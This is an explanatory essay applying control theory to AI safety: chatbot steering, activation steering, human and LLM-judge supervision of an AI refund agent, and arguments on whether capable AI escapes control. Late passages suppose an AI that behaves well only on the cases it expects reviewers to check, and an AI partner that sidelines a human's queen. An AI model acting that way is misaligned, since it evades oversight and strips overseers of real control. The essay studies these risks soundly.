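If users can steer a chatbot anywhere, an attacker can steer it towards harmful replies. Soatto and colleagues suggest giving the chatbot a control input, such as an extra instruction that it adds when a conversation becomes risky. A filter that waits for a complete harmful sentence may act too late, so they propose simulating many continuations of an unfinished sentence and estimating how often they end in harm. Recognising harm requires a classifier trained on harmful examples. Finding the best interventions against a skilled attacker is a hard optimisation problem, and they don't expect a practical solution for large models without further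 assumptions.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) works backwards from harmful outputs to define the set of internal states from which the model will produce harm whatever the available controls do. A safeguard has to act before the model enters this set, just as a driver heading for a cliff has to brake or turn while there is still room.

Staying outside the set doesn't protect against an attacker, however. A car parked at the top of the cliff is outside the set because its brakes can hold it, but someone could still drive it over the edge. To rule out harm from users, a developer has to show that no permitted user input leads to a harmful output. The method also relies on a trained classifier to mark which outputs are harmful, so it doesn't protect against harm that the classifier misses.

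### Measuring control in a conversation

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as a control process and estimate what a user can achieve with only black-box access. The state is the conversation so far, and the input is the user's next message. A measuring function turns the model's latest reply into a number or a category, such as its length or formality. The model is controllable on a set of outcomes if users can reach all of them from every opening line.

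The tester starts from one opening line, holds $m$ conversations with randomly chosen requests, and records the outcomes. The number of conversations needed follows from three steps:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into $N$ groups, and ignore any group with a probability below $p$.
2. The chance that all $m$ conversations miss a particular remaining group is at most $(1-p)^m$.
3. The chance that they miss at least one of the remaining groups is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the tester needs

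$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With 100 groups and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, that comes to 149 conversations, compared with 59 for a single group. The formula also requires at least $N$ conversations. It does not depend on any assumptions about how the model works. As with the rule of three, an outcome that never appears is probably rare for the kind of requests the tester sent, but it may still be possible.

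The tester estimates what is controllable by repeating this from many opening lines and keeping only the outcomes that appeared from all of them. Cheng and colleagues wanted to find the outcomes reachable from at least 90% of opening lines. For their formality test, which has ten groups, 62 opening lines with 200 conversations each (12,400 in total) would satisfy their formulas at 95% confidence.

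This second guarantee is flawed. Cheng and colleagues say the estimate never leaves out an outcome that belongs in it, but an outcome reachable from 95% of opening lines belongs in it and has only a 4% chance of being reachable from all 62 lines tried ($0.95^{62}$). The estimate is also likely to include outcomes that don't belong in it, because an outcome with a 4% chance of appearing in a conversation falls below the cutoff but will almost certainly appear at least once in 200 conversations. The results therefore show which outcomes appeared from every opening line the researchers tried, but don't reliably show which outcomes users can reach from 90% of opening lines.

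#### What the models could do

The researchers tested three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights. After each wrong answer, the user's next message gave the requested value and, for numerical tasks, the measured one, so this was closed-loop control. The table shows how much of the requested range the estimate covered after five turns, with five worked examples added to the first message.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
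|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | All | All |
| An even or odd number, as requested | Not all | All | Not all |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Not all | Not all | 80% |
| A sentence with an average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Without the examples, no model covered the whole range of formality. No model covered the whole range on every task, and success on one task didn't predict success on another. When asked for long words, Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

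The sampling guarantee can't cover the last row of the table. With the researchers' tolerance, the task has 80 groups of outcomes, but at most 20 of them can each have a probability of at least 5%. Even a model that always produced the requested output would leave most of the groups below the cutoff.

A model that can cover the range of outputs may still miss the specific value requested. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked to write text that was 25.65% formal. Its first attempt scored 12.27%, and after feedback it reached 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it wrote five replies that all scored above 99%. Those were within the allowed error of 10 percentage points, but the feedback hardly changed them. Across the models, feedback often made the replies overshoot the target in the other direction.

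In tests of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and no examples in the prompt, larger models covered more of the formality range. But the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model that ignored the request and produced every level equally often. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees don't carry over to other models, requests or ways of measuring.

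Image models had similar trouble. The best of them, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. The models also tended to put objects in the centre, whatever position the prompt specified. Two of them produced every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost no relation to the level requested.

### Why a model can be steerable in one test and not in another

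Bhargava and colleagues' success rate of over 97% is compatible with these failures because their task was easier. They could use any string of up to ten tokens, had access to the weights, and needed only one prompt that worked for each passage and target. Cheng and colleagues sent ordinary requests from a fixed template, measured a property of the whole reply, and required each outcome to be reached from every opening line.

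The last requirement alone makes a large difference. If a target is reachable from 97% of passages, and the failures are independent, the chance that it is reachable from every one of 62 passages is 15% ($0.97^{62}$). The 2023 kind of search is therefore more useful for judging whether attackers can force a bad output, while tests with ordinary requests are more useful for judging whether customers will get what they ask for.

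### Pushing on the activations

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations directly while it runs, usually by adding a direction associated with some concept. To find a direction for toxicity, for example, a researcher can subtract the average activations for harmless texts from those for toxic ones.

Steering a model's internal states enlarges the set of permitted inputs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt could produce. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a user could get the same result with a prompt. The proof doesn't rule out that a prompt could bring the model close to a steered state, and a prompt might also produce the same text from a different state. The proof doesn't cover models with rounded weights, although experiments on one such model were consistent with its conclusion.

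#### Predicting how a push spreads

Researchers who steer a model have to choose which layers to push, usually by trying them one by one. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) instead calculates how a push would spread, using the kind of linear equations to which Kalman's tests apply. It treats layers as time steps and the last token's activations as the state. For GPT-2-large, it reduces this state from 1,280 numbers to 32 and approximates each layer's effect by a matrix.

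The resulting model predicts each layer's *gain*, which is how much a small push there changes a final score for the concept. Nettasinghe and Joseph compared these predictions with the effects of real pushes on ten sets of texts, on subjects such as sentiment, irony and hate speech. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Agreement on the ranking of layers | Agreement on the gains themselves |
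|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

A researcher can also use the gains to divide a push among several layers. Suppose three layers have gains of 1, 2 and 2, and the researcher wants to raise the score by 9. The pushes with the smallest sum of squares are proportional to the gains, so they are 1, 2 and 2, and their squares sum to 9. Equal pushes of 1.8 would give a sum of 9.72, and a single push of 4.5 at the last layer would give 20.25. In GPT-2-large, the sum for equal pushes was often two to five times the sum for the calculated pushes, and the sum for pushing only the last layer was often about ten times as large as for the calculated pushes.

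These results are less general than the correlations may suggest. Almost any smooth system is approximately linear for a small enough push, so it is more surprising that 32 numbers are enough to predict the effect. The calculation holds the activations for earlier tokens fixed. This loses no accuracy at first, because earlier tokens in GPT-2 never depend on later ones, but the approximation leaves out the push's effect on the text that the model writes next. The final score is measured inside the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the text became more or less toxic. Three sizes of one old model family are also weak evidence for a general trend. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their model as deliberately local and recommend checking every calculated push in the full network.

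#### Signs that a method works only where someone fitted it

A linear model predicts that doubling a push doubles its effect. If a push of 0.1 raises the score by 0.2 but a push of 1 raises it by only 0.5 instead of 2, the larger push is outside the range where the linear model holds. A method fitted too narrowly may also fail when the prompt, the language or the network changes, or may make the text worse while changing the property it targets.

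*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports several failures of this kind. Researchers steered models to write like people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, and experts judged the answers. Excluding answers that were merely scrambled, steering reached its target in 22 of 26 answers to a prompt about Cinderella, but in only 11 of 25 to a prompt about where the speaker lives. Steering towards one type of aphasia worked in 40 of 50 answers from the Pythia models and 8 of 26 from GPT-2 XL and the Llama-2 models. When they steered towards another type, 37 of 90 answers were scrambled.

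The effect of steering by prompt can also vary by model and language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares prompts that favour government power with prompts that favour individual rights. These prompts strongly shifted Gemma 3 27B's answers in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them more in some languages than in others.

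More data will not always repair such failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that many methods may be unreliable because they add a straight-line direction for a concept that the model represents in a more complicated way. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 1.4 million steered texts to train a classifier that predicts from a model's first few steps whether the steering will work, which may let an operator detect failures early. On concepts outside its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the operator would still have to check the finished text.

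## Supervising AI systems with people or other models

An operator who checks a model's finished text before anyone acts on it is a regulator, so the limits on regulators apply to the operator. To apply those limits, we need to know which outcome the operator is meant to protect, what they can observe, what rule they follow, and what actions they can take.

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent pay 20,000 refunds a day. The shop wants to refund honest customers but not fraudsters. A reviewer compares the order history behind a refund with the customer's story and can block the payment. If she sees only the agent's one-line summary, she can't tell that a parcel reported lost actually arrived. If she needs two minutes to review a refund and the bank completes the payment within one, she can only try to get the money back. The statement "a human reviews the refunds" doesn't specify what she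 sees or whether she can act in time.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide supervision into control and oversight. *Control* is operational, takes place before or while a system runs, and is meant to prevent failures. *Oversight* either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event. It often finds failures, repairs damage, or gives people a reason to be more careful next time.

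A reviewer who blocks a payment exercises control, while an auditor who reads last month's refunds exercises oversight. For Manheim and Homewood, oversight also includes attacking a system before launch to find its weaknesses. Finding a weakness prevents nothing until somebody changes the system, so they conclude that preventive oversight always needs some form of control.

How a manager describes a system can depend on where they draw its boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at the end could be one system that includes a person, or an automated line that a person oversees from outside. Manheim and Homewood ask companies to write down which description they use, which risks the supervision method addresses and how it can fail, because the choice of description affects how people run the line.

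Whatever the label, a supervisor has to be able to detect failures. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can usefully watch a language model change complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't know what a change will affect. Automated tests can still catch some errors. As a simple measure of supervision, they suggest multiplying three rates:

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}.$$

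If the reviewer sees 1% of fraudulent refunds, recognises 90% of them and saves the money in half of the cases she recognises, she prevents 0.45% of the losses. The detection rate is the hardest to measure because the shop has no list of the frauds nobody noticed.

### What 200 decisions a day can settle

A reviewer who approves or rejects 200 refunds a day sends at most 200 bits of correction, one per decision. Her decisions have an entropy of only about 57 bits if she rejects one in twenty, and zero if she approves everything. Manheim and Homewood warn of processes like this, in which a person ticks a box but the design does not let her use her judgement.

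Suppose each refund independently has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and nothing marks the fraudulent ones in advance. Identifying exactly which of the 20,000 to block takes about 1,600 bits. The reviewer's 200 yes-or-no decisions can supply at most 200 bits, however skilled she is.

But she might not need to. She could write one standing rule: "Pay refunds only to the card that paid for the order." If every fraudster asks for the money on a different card, that rule stops all of them. The law of requisite variety still holds, because the regulator now includes the payment program, which compares two card numbers for each refund. The program collects the information about individual cases, and the reviewer only has to choose a good rule. (The rule would also block honest customers whose cards have expired, so she might spend her 200 decisions on them.)

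Also, no one has to match variety that doesn't affect who gets paid, such as the millions of ways the agent can word an apology.

A crude response can also be enough for a crude goal. The reviewer could stop every fraudulent refund with a single decision to suspend the agent, but honest customers would not get their money either. The 1,600 bits are necessary only because the shop wants to block fraudulent refunds and still pay honest customers.

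### Reducing variety and amplifying it

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, described two remedies for a supervisor with too little capacity. One is to use filters, samples, averages and summaries to *attenuate*, or reduce, the variety that reaches the supervisor. The other is to *amplify* the supervisor's own variety with extra staff, standing rules and automated assistants.

Suppose 200 of the day's refunds are fraudulent, and a filter sends the reviewer the 200 that look most suspicious. Of these, 140 are fraudulent and 60 are honest. She now sees 70% of the fraud instead of about 1%, with no extra work. But the other 60 frauds go through and don't appear in her records. If fraudsters learn what the filter looks for, she will find fewer frauds each week, and fraud may seem to be declining.

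To check the filter, she has to review some of the refunds it doesn't flag. If she reviewed 50 of these a day, chosen at random, she would find about one fraud a week. That would show that the filter misses some frauds, but estimating how many would take months.

Amplification can hide mistakes by repeating them. A reviewer who checks 200 refunds a day and is wrong about 1% of them makes two mistakes a day. A standing rule with the same error rate, applied to 20,000 refunds a day, makes 200 mistakes, all of the same kind. Adding supervisors helps less if they share a weakness. Five automated checkers that each miss 10% of frauds will all miss only one fraud in 100,000 if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they are copies of one model and miss the same cases.

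### Language models as judges

Many companies amplify their supervision with a *judge*, a second language model that checks the first one's output. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) examines such judges against requirements taken from Ashby and from Conant and Ashby: a stated goal, information about the disturbance and not just the error, enough variety, enough channel capacity, and a model of the system. The last requirement means only that the judge must be able to tell apart situations that deserve different verdicts.

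One study used seven public collections of tasks and varied the information given to the same judge. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant answered that its sources didn't give enough information. When the judge was given only this answer, it found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it identified one that contained a price range per square foot.

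In tests by Kumar and colleagues, using a more expensive judge did not make up for missing source documents. They ran three judges that differed widely in price on a collection of claims with human labels and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them.

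#### When a model acts on the judge's reports

The researchers then closed the loop, so that the judge's reports changed the output:

1. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, had written 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 constraints that a program can check, such as limits on length.
2. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each response and reported what was wrong.
3. The model that had written the response revised it.
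4. A program counted how many constraints the text satisfied before and after.

After receiving reports from a judge that saw only the responses, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, so the share they satisfied fell by 14.5 percentage points. When the models received only an instruction to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly complained about 185, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else.

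On 300 of the responses, Kumar and colleagues varied how many of the constraints the judge saw. The share of constraints satisfied fell by 0.120 when the judge saw none, rose by 0.042 when it saw 63% of them, and rose by 0.048 when it saw all of them, so most of the benefit came from the first 63%. This is better evidence about a regulator's need for information than about requisite variety, which they present it as testing, because they changed what the judge knew and not how many different reports it could write. It was also a single run, and the judge saw the partial list in a different format from the full one. On the same 300 responses, telling the models to revise without a judge's report raised the share by 0.059. The experiment therefore shows that an uninformed judge can do harm, but it doesn't show that an informed judge is better than no judge.

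#### Accuracy and bits

A further test on those 300 responses varied the form of the report.

| What the model received | Change in share of constraints satisfied | Satisfied constraints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 5 | +0.036 | Score names none |
| A list of constraint labels | +0.013 | 60.5% |
| Free text | +0.059 | 51.9% |
| The checking program's own list of failures | +0.074 | 1.2% |

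A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. The judge's scores had an entropy of only 1.56 bits, because the judge gave a 5 to 192 of the 298 responses it scored. The program's list led to the largest gain, even though it had less variety than either of the judge's lists of defects. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a report's accuracy mattered more than its number of bits.

This doesn't contradict Ashby's law in its entropy form, because a long report full of false complaints may contain little information about which constraints failed. Kumar and colleagues did not measure that information.

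The evidence for the conclusion is also weaker than the table suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a different order of results, and they noticed the connection with accuracy only after that prediction failed. They then correctly predicted the connection for two other collections, but each comparison ranked only three reports, so a random order would match one time in six. One of the three reports was also error-free by design. Of 81 predictions that they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the standard they had set.

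The evidence that an uninformed judge does harm is stronger than the evidence that an informed one helps. The harm grew as the loop ran longer, with the share of satisfied constraints falling from 85.1% to 68.3% over three rounds. It also appeared with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a follow-up that resembles many real products, the judge received the user's request without its constraints, as if they were in a hidden system prompt, and the share still fell by 8 points. An informed Haiku judge raised the share by 7.1 points, but on arithmetic problems an informed Gemini judge made the answers slightly worse. Larger models might also ignore bad advice more often than the two small ones in this study.

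Kumar and colleagues also tested attenuation. When the judge was given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. In a different task, asking the judge to restate the source before deciding lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Selecting passages may therefore lose less than summarising them, but nobody compared the two on the same task.

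### Whether more capable AI must escape control

Some writers use the law of requisite variety to argue that people cannot control AI systems more capable than themselves. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's concept "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook options. If he is right, the law can't settle the question without further premises about AI and what people want to protect.

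*Requisite Variety*, an essay on AI alignment, defines the requisite variety of a set of problems as the size of the smallest set of responses that includes an acceptable one for each problem. Suppose an agent can fail in 1,000 ways. If pausing it and undoing the last hour's work is an acceptable response to 990 of them, and each of the other ten needs its own response, 11 responses are enough.

The essay imagines a truthful AI that asks people for a decision whenever it is unsure, and describes four possible futures:

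- The decisions outgrow people's capacity, and they lose control.
- People enhance their own thinking and keep up.
- The AI grows, but the number of decisions that matter each day stays about the same.
- People give the AI a finite amount of information about what they want, and it needs no more.

The essay's summary says that people must greatly increase their mental capacity or eventually surrender control, but the last two futures the essay describes contradict this. The conclusion holds only if the number of separate decisions people must make keeps growing. The essay says it would be extremely lucky for that number to stay steady, but gives no evidence.

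#### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible. He limits the argument to the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. His argument from cybernetics has two parts:

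1. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator must model what it regulates. People cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot control it.
2. A superintelligence faces a nearly unlimited range of situations. To act safely in all of them it needs a nearly unlimited range of responses, and nobody can restrict these without removing the variety that safety requires.

The first part relies on the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, not their proof, which doesn't require a regulator to predict the system. The extra premise is that people could protect themselves only by predicting what the AI will do.

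The second part also assumes that restricting some responses must remove ones that safety requires, which isn't true of every restriction. A chess program can play an enormous number of different games, yet a simple referee program can block every illegal move. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's harmful actions would be as easy to recognise as illegal chess moves, but Ashby's law doesn't rule this out.

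Yampolskiy also argues that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that they would benefit from exercise. Decision-making shifts from the person in the first case entirely to the AI in the last. Yampolskiy considers the two in between compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

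To show that explicit control can't be complete, Yampolskiy offers the order "Disobey!", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This proves that no system can follow every conceivable order, but it doesn't show that failing to follow this one would cause any harm. The paradox matters only because Yampolskiy asks for safety and control with 100% certainty. He defends that standard by saying that partial safety doesn't exist where human survival is at stake. Yet he also says that a system that balances autonomy and control could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

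His worst case changes the calculations in one way. The reviewer's random checks work because a fraudulent refund is as likely to be checked as any other. An AI that could tell which refunds she would check might behave well only on those, like a model that recognises tests. Whether it did so would depend on its goals and on what it could detect, and the theorems don't determine either.

#### The Queen's Dilemma

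*The Queen's Dilemma* concerns people who keep the formal right to intervene but lose the power to affect the outcome. In its example, an AI plays White in a chess game against a human and another AI, who play as a team. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. If the human tells the AI partner to win above all else, the partner may arrange the pieces so that the queen can do little damage, even though the human can still make every move the rules allow.

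A reviewer might keep her veto over refunds but lose control over what the agent gives customers, because it starts to send store credit instead, which nobody reviews. The shop could test for this by asking whether the results would change if she decided differently. If they would not, her 200 decisions provide no control.

The essay also says that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems", but doesn't explain how. A reader asked in the comments for the missing steps, and guessed that the essay treats people as the regulator and the AI as a source of disturbances with more possible moves than people have.

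That inference assumes that a more capable system has more variety, which the essay's own chess example makes doubtful. A grandmaster and a beginner in the same position have the same legal moves, and the grandmaster wins by choosing better ones. A defender of the inference could reply that the real shortage is in the human's capacity to select good responses, which Ashby treated as the essence of intelligence. But this reply also assumes that the AI's moves threaten something people care about and that no single response, such as stopping the game, deals with many of them at once.

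Another objection in the comments concerns the instruction to win above all else. The human evidently wants to take part as well as to win. A perfectly aligned partner would consider both wishes and sometimes accept a weaker position to give the human a real choice. The dilemma therefore arises when the AI's instructions leave out part of what people want. The essay claims that even perfectly aligned systems might restrict human agency, but it needs another reason why such systems would disregard the human's wish to take part.

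### What people lose when they lose control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of loss of control on people's goals, whereas most writers on the subject define it as a failure to constrain an AI. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do, or an honest lottery, because they can't reliably win it.

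By this definition, control requires four things. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their means must have enough variety to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the different parts must be compatible, as when a delivery company's drivers and managers both want parcels to arrive on time.

Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of their examples, a court receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine. Suppose its experts can check 100 exhibits a week. If the number of doubtful exhibits rises from 80 a week to 800, most will go unchecked, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. The law of requisite variety applies more directly here than to superintelligence, because the exhibits and experts can be counted. Applying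 the law this way still assumes that the court must check each exhibit separately. A rule excluding recordings without a verified origin might reduce the number to what the experts can check.

A company might achieve all its goals even if it cannot predict or restrict much of what its AI system does. Yampolskiy would say that the company lacks control of the AI, while Chin and colleagues could say that the company is in control. They mean different things by "control", so a proof that people cannot fully constrain an AI would not by itself show that people have lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

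Kalman's test for controllability starts from a system's known equations, so it can't show that an unfamiliar system is uncontrollable. A thermostat, for example, works in houses whose heat loss nobody has measured. The test also requires no feedback, though Manheim and Homewood cite Kalman's work for the claim that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. They need a different premise for their claim that controls are impossible to design if a system's context changes or nobody has limited what it can do. For an AI system in a changing setting, the premise would be that no simple response keeps its failures within acceptable limits, and whether that is true depends on the system and the setting.
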